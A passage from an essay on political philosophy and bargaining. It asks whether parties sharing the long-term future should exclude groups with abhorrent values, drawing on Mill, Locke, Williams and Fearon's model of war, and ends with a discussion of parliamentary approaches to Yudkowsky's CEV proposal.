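MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would bring most people to the same moral view. People today agree on the value of many things, partly because some of them, such as health, help with almost any goal, and partly because people have done very little moral reflection. Two people who set off from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. If there is a moral truth, people might still not want to act on it, or might avoid learning something that would oblige them to make sacrifices. If there isn't one, there is no obvious reason for people with different starting points to converge.

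Past moral progress is weaker evidence than it seems that reflection would change harmful values. Britain pressed many countries to abolish the slave trade, and the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government. Changes like these show that societies can drop a practice under pressure, but not that a slaveholder would have come to oppose slavery if he had thought about it for long enough.

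This weakens Habryka's position less than it may seem to. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to produce a nearly ideal future, which requires agreement on details such as which experiences are best. People could disagree about all those details and still reject torture. To agree about harmful values, they would only need to reject cruelty after reflection, even if their other values still differed.

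Their other worry, which is more relevant here, is that people may not reflect at all, or may ignore the result. Someone buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that after endless ethical reflection he would give the money to strangers, but he would probably buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to see their idealised selves as alien. They also expect many to choose AI advisers who share their outlook, just as politicians choose like-minded human advisers.

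Zach Stein-Perlman thought Putin would probably not use new technology to reflect deeply. Habryka doubted this would hold for centuries or millennia, because Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have to work hard to stay the same for so long. But another commenter noted that Putin could become much more intelligent without questioning his values, and might decide to lock them in. An indifferent ruler might not change either, since learning more about his victims would not necessarily make him care about them.

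### What evidence would help

The most useful studies would follow people in extreme movements for many years, starting before any of them left. Researchers could ask them periodically what they believe, whom they want to see punished and how severely. Habryka's view would look stronger if those who lost their faith also lost the wish to see their enemies suffer. If the wish often remained, that would support the commenter who thought hell could become part of a person's idea of justice.

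Interviews with former members can't by themselves settle whether reflection would change harmful values, because people who leave may have been less committed from the start. They may also leave for reasons that have little to do with reflection, such as prison, exhaustion or a new family. When the psychologist John Horgan interviewed former terrorists in the 2000s, he found that almost all had stopped taking part but most had not given up their radical views. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a change in values, though few of them had conditions for reflection like those Yudkowsky or Habryka imagine.

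Researchers could also go back to the people who said they would create a hell. They could ask believers whether they would still want one if God did not, let people discuss the question with someone who disagrees, and ask again a month later. If support fell from 12% to 1%, the original answers were probably careless or easy to change. If it stayed at 10%, it would be harder to argue that reflection removes such values. A similar study could ask people with high sadism scores whether they would remove the trait if they could. Althaus says some would, but does not know how many. Some might say yes only because they were ashamed to say no, so researchers could also offer a treatment and see who accepted it.

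## Who may judge a value too abhorrent, and how often judges err

Even if the parties knew exactly how many people wanted to create a hell, they would still have to decide whether anyone should lose their share of the future for wanting that. They might misjudge the value, just as a court with every right to decide a case may still convict an innocent person. Or they might judge it correctly but have no right to impose their judgement on others. A man may be right that his neighbour drinks too much, but that does not entitle him to lock up her wine.

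### Mill on assuming infallibility

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument about error in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. He objected to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, even in defence of his own most solemn convictions, though he had no objection to feeling sure.

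Mill considers the objection that governments have to act on judgements that may be wrong. Some have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight, so perhaps they may also suppress doctrines they honestly think harmful. Mill answers that we can rely on an opinion only because its critics have been free to refute it and have failed, so a government that silences those critics loses its grounds for confidence in the opinion.

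This answer supports a sadist's freedom of speech more than his claim to a galaxy. The parties can refuse him the galaxy and still leave their judgement open to challenge if they let him argue freely for cruelty. They would fail Mill's condition if he also lost the means to make his case, which could happen if he had no vote, no money and no way to reach an audience.

Mill's historical examples are more troubling for anyone who wants to exclude a group. He thought the Athenians who condemned Socrates for impiety and immorality honestly believed him guilty. Marcus Aurelius was, in Mill's view, as wise and gentle as any ruler, yet he persecuted the Christians because he feared their religion would dissolve society. Parties who share the future and restrain only those who threaten that arrangement would rely on the same kind of reason. Mill also denied that truth always survives persecution.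 By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time.

### Locke's exceptions

John Locke, in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), argued that governments exist to protect people's lives, liberty and property, so they may not forbid beliefs that injure nobody. A Catholic who thinks the bread at Mass is the body of Christ does his neighbour no harm. But Locke thought a ruler should not tolerate anyone whose doctrines would undermine society, sects that claim special privileges such as a right to break promises to heretics, or sects that refuse to teach toleration. He also excluded churches whose members put themselves under a foreign ruler, and he excluded atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them.

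Locke's example of foreign allegiance is a Muslim who obeys the Mufti of Constantinople, but readers have usually thought Locke also meant Catholics, because they obeyed the pope. The historian Mark Goldie notes in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that modern readers find Locke's exclusion of Catholics and atheists disconcerting.

Part of Locke's list still looks sensible. He describes sects that ask for toleration only until they are strong enough to seize the government and their neighbours' property, and few people would want to give such a sect more power. His case against atheists also starts from a reasonable principle, that people who live together must be able to trust one another's promises, but he was wrong to think that atheists would not keep theirs. Pierre Bayle had already argued in 1686 that any sincere person can recognise basic moral duties through reason, with or without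 religion. As Forst explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayle therefore extended toleration to people who had no faith.

Locke's mistake was still part of English law in 1857, when, Mill reports, a court denied a foreigner justice against a thief because the foreigner had no religious belief. The law accepted evidence only from people who professed belief in a God and an afterlife. Mill pointed out that atheists willing to lie could still testify, so the rule excluded only the honest ones. Requiring each group to renounce cruelty before receiving its galaxy would have the same problem, because sadists willing to lie would pass.

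### Why we are probably wrong about something

Locke could not tell which of his exceptions later readers would reject, and we are in the same position with our own. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility, such as slavery or the Holocaust.

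Our generation is unlikely to be the first to get everything right. Almost every past society had moral blind spots, and most of its members probably thought their values were right. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they still crucified people and kept slaves.

The other reason is arithmetical. Suppose we are 95% confident in each of 15 independent judgements, for example that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe and that our treatment of the world's poor is not one. The chance that all 15 are correct is 0.95^15, or about 46%. So it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong, even though we have good reason to trust each of them. Williams thinks the actual list is much longer.

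If the parties listed 15 values to exclude and were 95% sure of each, they would have a 54% chance of excluding at least one by mistake. That figure depends on the judgements being independent. If one prejudice lay behind several entries, the chance of at least one mistake would be lower, but a list with any mistakes would probably contain several.

However, this argument does not favour inclusion, because our unnoticed mistake could be tolerating something monstrous, as slaveholding societies did and as we may be doing with animals. Williams makes a similar point about foreign wars. A country may be fighting too many and killing people without justification, or too few and abandoning people to tyrants, so it has no morally safe option. Parties who include everyone because they might be wrong still put potential victims at risk.

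### Judgements that are firmer than the doubts

Some judgements seem more secure than any argument for doubting them. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by saying that he was surer he had hands than of any premise in their arguments. One can be similarly sure that torturing people for pleasure is wrong, so an argument implying that it might be permissible probably contains a mistake. *How Far Can Tolerance Go* takes a similar view of grave wrongs: restricting someone's liberty is often a minor wrong compared with what he would otherwise do, and some wrongs may never be right to tolerate.

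Williams's history supports this reply. The societies he describes erred by torturing, enslaving and exploiting people. None of them erred by condemning torture for pleasure too strongly. The judgement also meets Mill's condition, since people in many countries have long been free to defend such torture and have persuaded hardly anyone.

Marcus Aurelius was presumably sure of his judgement against the Christians, so the parties should rely on firm conviction only when the judgement has survived open criticism from people with different beliefs and interests. The judgement that torture for pleasure is wrong meets this test. The judgement that endless punishment is wrong is less secure, because many thoughtful believers have defended hell as just. The judgement that it is wrong to rule contented subjects is even less secure.

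People who are certain that a value is abhorrent can also be mistaken about who holds it. Jurors may be certain that murder is wrong and still convict the wrong man. A group accused of sadism might be practising a painful ritual among willing adults, or its enemies might have invented the charge.

### A rule for deciding under doubt

The parties could weigh these risks with a simple formula. Let q be the chance that their judgement against a group is mistaken, either because its value is not so bad or because the group doesn't hold it. If they include the group, they suffer a loss when the judgement was correct, which has a probability of 1 − q. If they exclude the group, they suffer a loss when the judgement was mistaken, which has a probability of q. To keep the expected loss as low as possible, they should exclude the group if

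(1 − q) × loss from wrongly including > q × loss from wrongly excluding.

Suppose the parties are 80% sure that the group's value is abhorrent, so q is 0.2. Wrongly including the group would cause a loss of 5, and wrongly excluding it would cause a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.8 × 5 = 4 from including it and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from excluding it, so the parties should exclude it. If the two losses were swapped, they should include it, even though they would still be 80% sure that its value is abhorrent.

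| q | Loss from wrongly including | Loss from wrongly excluding | Expected loss if they include | Expected loss if they exclude | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | Exclude |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Include |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Exclude |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Include |

The parties should include a value only if q, the probability that it deserves inclusion, is above a threshold. That threshold is the loss from wrongly including the value divided by the sum of the losses from wrongly including and wrongly excluding it. If the loss is 5 for wrongly including the value and 1 for wrongly excluding it, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. If the losses are reversed, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

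They can also give the group a share but restrict how the share is used. Suppose this would remove four fifths of either loss. In the table's second row, the expected loss would be a fifth of 0.8 plus a fifth of 1.0, or 0.36, which is lower than the loss from including or excluding the group outright. In the first row it would be 0.84, so exclusion is still better. On these assumptions, a restriction is most useful when inclusion and exclusion have similar expected losses.

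A serious weakness of the formula is that somebody has to supply the numbers. A fanatic is certain he is right, so he sets q at zero. The expected loss from excluding people is then also zero, and he will exclude everyone whose inclusion would cause him any loss. He could reach the same result by exaggerating the loss from including people. If he believes a rival faith sends souls to hell forever, he may treat the loss from including it as infinite. Under the formula, he should then exclude its followers even if he is 99% sure he has misjudged them.

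A sensible person can make a milder version of this mistake by basing his estimate of q on how sure he feels. The parties would do better to start from the track record of past judgments. If later judges had overturned a quarter of comparable exclusions, q should start at about 0.25, and the parties should lower it only for a reason that earlier judges lacked. But nobody has a good count of such cases, and a fanatic would deny that his case was comparable. The formula can help a careful judge reason, but it would be dangerous to let each party apply it to the others.

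### Who has the standing to decide

Parties who correctly judge a value to be abhorrent still need the right to enforce that judgement on people who disagree, and being correct doesn't give them that right.

Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, accepts that MacAskill means well but says he presumes to legislate for humanity without authorisation from the living or the unborn. MacAskill, whose book argues for giving great weight to the long-term future, writes that if some set of values is going to become permanent, "we" should push for values that are open-minded and morally exploratory. Schliesser also thinks that wanting many values to survive falls short of accepting deep moral disagreement, which requires tolerating close-minded people too.

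Locke asked who should judge when subjects think their ruler has exceeded his powers, and answered "God alone". He added that where the law provides no judge, people settle the matter by force. Parties who want to avoid force need a procedure for judging, and the obvious procedures have different faults.

Majority vote is a dangerous way to decide who belongs, even though it gives everyone an equal say. If 100 parties could expel others by majority vote and divide what the losers leave behind, 51 of them could expel the other 49. Then 26 of those 51 could expel the other 25, and after seven such votes only two parties would remain. Greed alone could motivate every vote, even if no party held an abhorrent value.

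The parties can prevent this by requiring a supermajority of the original members. If every expulsion needs 67 votes out of the original 100, the parties can't expel more than 33, because the remaining 67 could expel another only if it voted for its own expulsion. But 34 parties with a harmful value can protect one another. A smaller group might also win the votes it needs, for example by offering resources to parties who care little about its victims.

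A constitutional court has to hear evidence and give reasons, and its judges can be people with no stake in the result. That makes it better than a vote at deciding whether a particular group did what it is accused of. But judges tend to share the prejudices of their time, as the English judges did when they turned away atheists. They also apply a test that someone else wrote, so a court can't show that the test was fair.

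The parties could try to solve that problem by agreeing on a test before they know who will fail it. Each would want the test to be strict enough to protect itself, but narrow enough that it would not lose its share over something minor. This works well for acts such as building weapons that could destroy a neighbour's settlements, because any party might one day be the culprit or the victim. It works less well for cruelty, because sadists already know that a ban on torture would apply to them and so have no reason to accept it. If the other parties go ahead without the sadists, they face the objection Friedman made to Rawls, that they chose the people whose agreement counts. The parties know less about their descendants. A kind community may have cruel heirs in a thousand years, and its members could accept a test that would restrain those heirs.

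The best arrangement would probably combine these procedures. The parties would agree on the test in advance, independent judges would decide whether a group had failed it, and a supermajority of the original members would have to confirm any expulsion. A sadist who never agreed to the test would still have a complaint about its legitimacy, and the others would have to answer that his victims never agreed to be tortured.

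### Whether the excluded must have a hearing

Forst bases toleration on a right to justification, so everyone affected should take part as a free and equal citizen in setting the limits of toleration. On this view, the parties owe a hearing even to a group whose guilt is obvious, because they are about to use power over its members and owe them reasons.

Mill would support a hearing for the sake of accuracy. He notes that even the Catholic Church, which he considered the most intolerant of churches, listened to a "devil's advocate" argue against declaring someone a saint before it did so. A sadist probably won't persuade anyone that his pleasure justifies torture, but he might prove that his accusers have confused him with somebody else, that he gave up his plans years ago, or that fiction would satisfy him.

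A hearing need not give the accused group a veto. If the group is about to attack, the others may restrain it first and hear it afterwards. The potential victims also need someone to speak for them. If only the accused group and its neighbours can speak, the hearing will focus on what each side would lose and neglect the beings who would suffer most.

### Violence in liberalism's name

Most people who write about limits on fanatics are liberals, and one reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian scholar of sociology, doubted that liberals are good at recognising the dangers of their own views. The reader pointed to the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. Western governments that presented liberal democracy as a universal path to freedom encouraged the killers and gave them intelligence support.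 The reader concluded that danger can come from confident, apparently rational worldviews as well as from fanatics on the margins.

One of the essay's authors agreed that the massacres were among the worst atrocities of the twentieth century and that the United States bore substantial responsibility for its part in them. But he blamed fanatical anti-communism, and said the Central Intelligence Agency had to hide such operations from Congress and the public because they violated liberal principles. He added that a free press, independent courts and elections help liberal democracies discover and condemn their own crimes.

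Other readers thought this was too easy, because communists also condemn Stalin for betraying communist principles. The author replied that the cases differ because Leninists intend to concentrate power in one party and suppress its enemies, whereas liberals have to break their own rules to do so.

That is a fair defence of liberal institutions compared with Leninist ones, but it doesn't show that liberals can be trusted to decide whom to exclude. The American officials who supported the killings also believed they were defending freedom against fanatics. The government later declassified documents about their role, but this could not help the people who had been killed. A judge who treats his own side's crimes as lapses and his rivals' crimes as proof of what they really believe will set q too low whenever he judges a rival.

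### Judging conduct or belief

Another reader of the essay asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical, and proposed limiting everyone's power instead of filtering beliefs. The parties could apply the same idea to exclusion by judging groups by what they do. Outsiders can check conduct more easily than belief, and a group that knows which acts will forfeit its share can avoid them. Locke misjudged atheists because he predicted their conduct from their beliefs without checking whether they broke more promises than other people.

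Excluding people for their beliefs also encourages them to hide what they think. Mill observed that even mild social intolerance leads people to disguise their opinions without giving them up. If the parties punish groups for admitting to cruel wishes, they will soon know much less about which groups to watch.

But judging groups by their conduct may come too late for the victims. Nobody has yet governed a galaxy, so the parties have no record to examine, and a group's first offence could harm billions of beings before anyone found out. The parties could therefore also act on declared plans and preparations. A retributivist who believes that sinners deserve endless pain has done nothing yet, but if he announces that he will build a hell and starts designing it, the others can treat this as a threat, much as the police treat a man who has bought a gun and named his victim.

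### Provisional and final exclusion

Williams recommends that a society that may be making terrible mistakes keep its policies easy to change. He criticises the US Eighteenth Amendment, which banned alcohol in 1919, because a later majority that had seen the results still needed a supermajority to repeal it. He prefers sunset clauses, which end a policy automatically unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it.

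An exclusion could work in the same way. The parties might hold a group's resources in trust for fifty years, then hand them over unless a new supermajority voted to keep them. This would reduce the loss from a mistake. In the table's second row, where wrongly excluding the group causes a loss of 5, the parties should include it. If they could return most of what they had withheld, reducing that loss to 1, exclusion would have an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for inclusion. A temporary exclusion can therefore be justified even when the parties are too uncertain to justify a permanent one.

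The parties would have to prevent the trustees from using the resources during the exclusion, or the trustees would have a reason to keep renewing it. The parties would also have to let the group's members keep speaking and organising, since otherwise nobody might be left to claim the share when the fifty years ended.

Another of Williams's examples is a warning against permanent inclusion. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, even through a later amendment. Its supporters hoped to avert the Civil War, but it was never ratified. Williams thinks that even defenders of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. A permanent grant to sadists in return for peace would have the same fault. If the parties instead gave the sadists a small territory for a limited time, under inspection,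 they could refuse to renew the grant, unless the sadists had used the time to become too strong to remove.

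## What excluding a party costs

The formula for deciding under doubt counted a loss from exclusion only when the parties had misjudged a group. Exclusion can also lead to losses when they have judged the group correctly, because a group that gets no share of the future may fight for one.

### A small model of exclusion and war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on how to divide what they would fight over. He concluded that a deal both sides prefer to war should nearly always exist, and that rational states fight only when something keeps them from finding the deal or from trusting each other to keep it.

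His reasoning also applies to a party left out of a settlement. Suppose the whole future is worth 1 to that party, and it can fight for all of it. It would win with probability p, and would lose c by fighting whether or not it wins. Fighting is worth p − c to it on average. If p is no greater than c, it has nothing to gain from fighting, so the others can exclude it without a fight. If p is greater than c, it will fight unless it gets a share of at least p − c.

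Suppose p is 0.10, c is 0.04, and the others' losses from fighting would be 0.05. The party expects 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 from fighting, so it fights if the others give it nothing. The others expect 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so they could give away up to 0.15 without doing worse than they would by fighting. Any share between 0.06 and 0.15 leaves both sides better off than fighting. If the party settles for just over 0.06, the others keep almost 0.94, about 0.09 more than they would expect from fighting.

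Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what each side stands to win, so c depends on both how many soldiers a party would lose and how much it wants the prize. The same losses matter less to a zealot who wants every galaxy than to a moderate who would be happy with one. Zealots are therefore harder to exclude than moderates with equally strong armies.

The result also requires that the stakes can be divided and that neither side likes to gamble everything on a war. Galaxies are easy to divide. The assumption about gambling is less likely to hold for fanatics, and Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

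### What horror does to the bargain

Horror at a party's values can be a reason to agree to give it a small share, as it was with the sadists who would settle for one galaxy in a hundred, even though people who feel that horror may think they should fight before giving the party anything. The model shows how small the share has to be for that to be true.

Let h be the harm the others see in the party holding a piece of the future, beyond their own loss of that piece. If they think a galaxy of torture is as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good, h is 1. A deal that gives the party a share x is then better for the others than fighting by (1 + h) × (0.10 − x) + 0.05.

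| How bad the party's use of its share is (h) | Others' gain from a deal at 0.06 | Others' gain from a deal at 0.12 | Largest share they would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no horror) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.11 |

The others' horror at the party's values strengthens the case for a deal only if the deal gives the party a share of the future below 0.10, its chance of winning everything by fighting. Above 0.10, the party gets more from the deal than it would get on average by fighting, so the horror weakens the case. However great their horror, the others would still prefer giving the party 0.10 to fighting, and the party would accept as little as 0.06.

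All this assumes that harm grows in proportion to territory. If it doesn't, the others may prefer to fight, as in the earlier example of the sadists with a tenth of the power.

A restriction on use can avoid this problem. If the party agrees not to torture anyone and the others can enforce the ban, the others lose only the resources they hand over, while a fight would still risk everything. With h at 1, they would hand over a share of up to 0.25 for such a deal. Suppose the party values a restricted share at 30% of an unrestricted one. It would then need a share of 0.20 to match the 0.06 it expects from fighting, which is less than 0.25, so a deal is possible. But no restricted share would satisfy a sadist who wanted only cruelty.

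### Hidden values, nervous neighbours and new allies

We have assumed so far that the other parties know who holds the abhorrent value and how hard its holders would fight. But the threat of exclusion encourages people to disguise their values, as Mill warned. If the others don't suspect a party, they can't offer it harmless substitutes or bargain with it over restrictions.

States have similar reasons to hide their strength. According to Fearon, Russia's leaders were almost certain before the war of 1904 that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it. Russia therefore underestimated Japan and refused to compromise.

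Uncertainty of this kind can make a risky offer rational. Suppose the others think there is an 80% chance that the excluded party would lose 0.09 in a war and a 20% chance that it would lose only 0.04. An offer just above 0.06 would keep the peace in either case and leave the others with about 0.94. An offer just above 0.01 would leave them with about 0.99 if the party accepts and an expected 0.85 if it fights. The smaller offer is better for them on average, at about 0.96, even though it carries a 20% risk of war.

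Parties that keep their shares may also start to worry. As an invented example, suppose three parties with unpopular values hold shares of 0.10 each, and each sees a 20% chance that it will be the next to lose everything. Each could reasonably spend up to 0.02 to remove that risk, perhaps on weapons or secret reserves. Together they might spend 0.06, about as much as it would have taken to make peace with the party already excluded. The fear would be smaller if the parties had agreed in advance on a narrow test, such as a ban on torture, because a community with no wish to torture anyone would have little reason to worry. A vaguer test, such as a ban on "fanaticism", may give that same community a lot to fear.

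Excluded groups can also join forces. Suppose two parties each have a 4% chance of winning alone, at a cost of 0.05, so neither would fight. If they would have a 10% chance together, at a joint cost of 0.06, fighting becomes worthwhile. The others could then exclude either party without provoking a fight, but not both.

Fanatics make difficult allies, though. Althaus and his co-authors point out that communists despise religious fundamentalism as reactionary superstition, while religious fanatics condemn communism as godless. Yet Stalin and Hitler cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact. Sadists and retributivists would be even less natural allies, since retributivists would presumably want sadists in hell, but they might set that conflict aside until they had won.

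There is a little evidence that exclusion makes people more willing to fight. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) studied 38 young men from the Moroccan community around Barcelona who had expressed willingness to support or commit violence for jihadist causes. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values, some of which were sacred to them, meaning that they would not give them up for material benefits.

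The men then played a two-minute computer game of catch with what they thought were three Spanish players. Half of them received the ball only twice in 30 throws. Afterwards, the excluded men were more willing to fight for values that had not been sacred to them, and they remained highly willing to fight for their sacred values. The men who received a fair share of throws showed no similar change.

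The number of values that became sacred did not differ significantly between the groups. The study was also small, and Pretus and colleagues measured what the men said shortly after a game, not whether they would fight. The study is weak evidence about permanent exclusion, although losing a share of the future would be a far greater insult than not being thrown a ball.

### The case against paying

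Someone who accepts these calculations can still object that making a deal with one dangerous party may encourage others to become dangerous. In the first example, a deal at 0.06 leaves the others 0.09 better off than a war would. If two more parties see this, arm themselves and get 0.06 each, the others lose another 0.12 and would have done better to fight the first party. Some voting rules can also reward a wish to do harm, even when nobody has an army.

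Fearon describes states that fight to show other possible opponents that they will not give in. Some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. Small groups can also fight for their reputation. Fearon suggests that the Finns and the Chechens fought much stronger enemies partly to show that they would be hard to subjugate. An excluded party might do the same, so excluding it could lead to war even when p is less than c and the party is too weak to gain from the war itself.

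A share can also make a party stronger. Suppose receiving a share of 0.06 raises its chance of winning a later war from 0.10 to 0.20. It can then demand at least 0.16, which leaves the others with 0.84. They would have expected 0.85 from fighting at the start, so if the second bargain would last much longer than the first, they should fight now. The party might sincerely want to promise never to ask for more, since that would spare it a war, but nobody could enforce the promise.

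Fearon thinks this happened between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell (2006) argues that when the prize in such a dispute seems impossible to divide, the real problem is that the parties can't trust each other's commitments.

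Fearon notes that this kind of war can happen only if even the smallest possible transfer of territory would sharply change the military odds. Parties to a settlement might therefore avoid it by handing over resources gradually, or by choosing resources that are hard to turn into weapons. Such resources would be difficult to find if almost any resource could power a weapons factory.

Fanatics are especially poor partners for a deal. Drawing partly on Fearon, Althaus and his co-authors list five causes of war and argue that fanaticism worsens four of them, including overconfidence. In 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS), with perhaps $2 billion and tens of thousands of fighters, took on a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its military. If the party in the example believed its chance of winning was 30%, it would demand at least 0.26, and the others would refuse.

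Fanatics also treat some things as sacred and will not trade them. Their leaders are usually autocrats who need not suffer the harm from the wars they start. Some ordinary followers may not restrain these leaders, because they see death for the cause as an honour. If a party regards martyrdom as a gain, c can fall below zero, and the party may prefer war to any share the others would offer.

The last of the four causes is the difficulty of making believable promises. Althaus and his co-authors think people find fanatics' threats more credible than their promises. A fanatic who threatens to kill heretics may have killed some already, but if he promises to help them, they know he still thinks they deserve punishment. The cause that fanaticism affects least is uncertainty about the other side's strength and resolve, although a taste for risk might worsen that too.

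These are good reasons to doubt that a deal with fanatics would last, but several of them are also reasons to expect an excluded fanatic to fight. Someone who wrongly believes that God will give him victory won't accept exclusion peacefully, so the realistic alternative to making a deal with him is to exclude him and prepare for war.

Defending against a party may cost less than paying it. If better defences reduced the party's chance of winning from 0.10 to 0.04, a rational party would gain nothing by fighting, and the others would save money if the defences cost less than 0.06. Althaus and his co-authors think that future technology may strongly favour defenders. That would make it easier to exclude a party that held no territory, but harder to stop cruelty in territory the party already controlled.

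### When better offers make people angrier

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people will trade what they consider sacred. It surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, but 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists.

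The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version of one experiment with settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace and would not have to absorb any Palestinian refugees. The second version added American aid of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. Since the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, this concession changed little in practice.

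People who merely had a strong preference against compromise became less angry and less supportive of violent opposition when the researchers added money or, in some versions, a life free of violence to a proposed compromise. Moral absolutists instead became angrier and more supportive of violence. The pattern was the same among settlers and Palestinians.

Symbolic concessions worked better. When the other side gave up something sacred, the odds that a settler would strongly support violence against the deal fell by three-quarters. Palestinian students' odds of intense anger and disgust roughly halved, as did refugees' odds of saying they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deals would succeed, so greater trust probably doesn't explain the difference.

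These deals were hypothetical, and participants who were less angry about a deal would not necessarily have accepted it. Still, they had a direct stake in a real conflict, which makes the results more relevant than those of a classroom exercise. The results also raise a difficulty for Fearon's view that states can make almost any dispute divisible by adding payments or drawing lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to share out construction contracts. Moral absolutists may reject a deal because the payment insults them. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) argues that sacred things can be indivisible in practice because people feel so strongly about them.

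The experiments are most relevant to retributivists who consider eternal punishment a sacred duty. Offering them an extra galaxy to give up their hell might make them more willing to fight for it. They might respond better if their neighbours also gave up something sacred, or promised not to burn their holy books. A sadist who simply enjoys cruelty may not hold it sacred, so he might accept a generous offer of other pleasures.

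The people who exclude others can also hold sacred values. In the model, a large enough saving outweighs their horror. But someone who believes that nobody may ever consent to torture will not accept a hell in return for a 9% saving, and may be outraged by the suggestion. A deal that allows torture could therefore fail because decent people reject it, even if the sadists would accept it.

### Munich and Vienna

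Margalit condemned the Munich Agreement because it was made with Hitler, but it also failed as a bargain. It gave Germany the Sudetenland, which contained most of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications. Less than six months later, in March 1939, Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands, including the Škoda arms works. German divisions later used Czech-built tanks to invade France. The concession made the next one harder to refuse, and nobody could enforce Hitler's promise to stop. But Britain gained a year to build fighters and radar, so historians still argue about which side the delay helped more.

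By the end of May 1940, the British War Cabinet had decided not to negotiate with Germany under any circumstances, although Britain's military prospects looked bleak. One explanation is that nobody could trust Hitler to keep a deal. Atran acknowledges this argument but gives more weight to Britain's attachment to its liberal values and national identity.

The settlement after the Napoleonic Wars is the best-known case for including a defeated enemy. In 1814 the allies left France roughly the borders it had held before its wars of conquest and let its representative, Talleyrand, take part in the main talks at the Congress of Vienna. After Napoleon returned in 1815 and lost at Waterloo, they imposed harsher terms, including an indemnity and an army of occupation. But the troops left in 1818, and France joined the other great powers in managing European affairs. The great powers did not go to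 war with one another again until the Crimean War, almost forty years after Waterloo.

The allies included France after defeating it, and they kept an alliance ready in case it attacked again. France got back little that would help it win another war. At Munich, Britain and France made a concession that further strengthened a government whose power was already growing. The same generosity might have failed in 1814 too if France had still been as powerful as it was when Napoleon dominated Europe.

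Vienna is weaker evidence for including people with abhorrent values. The allies had put a Bourbon king back on the French throne, and he wanted much the same kind of Europe as they did. They kept a place for France but excluded Napoleon, whom they considered dangerous, declaring him an outlaw when he returned and exiling him to Saint Helena after Waterloo. Including France didn't stop much of its army from rallying to him in 1815, but it gave the country a reason to accept the settlement once he was gone.

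## How bargaining rules can reward the wish to harm

Under some voting rules, a party can gain bargaining power just by wanting to hurt people, even if it has no weapons to threaten them with. Thomas Cederborg noticed this in a version of CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want under better conditions. That version gives everyone alive an equal vote, yet a tiny group that wants the rest to suffer could control the result.

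### A parliament with a delegate for everyone

The voting rule began as advice for a person unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that such a person imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who gives egoism a 90% probability and utilitarianism 10% will mostly live for themselves, but the utilitarian delegates can give up influence on other matters to win something they care about more, such as a donation to research on existential risks.

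Under an ordinary majority vote, the egoists would never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The utilitarians then seem to have a 10% chance of getting their way completely, so the egoists have a reason to offer them something. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know that. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour the same method because it protects minorities without the risk that an option almost everyone rejects will win by luck.

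Yudkowsky suggested on Arbital that such a parliament could also settle disagreements between people. In what Cederborg calls parliamentary CEV, every living human has a delegate who argues for what that person would want after extrapolation. Separate votes can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so Cederborg assumes a single vote on what the AI should do with the whole future.

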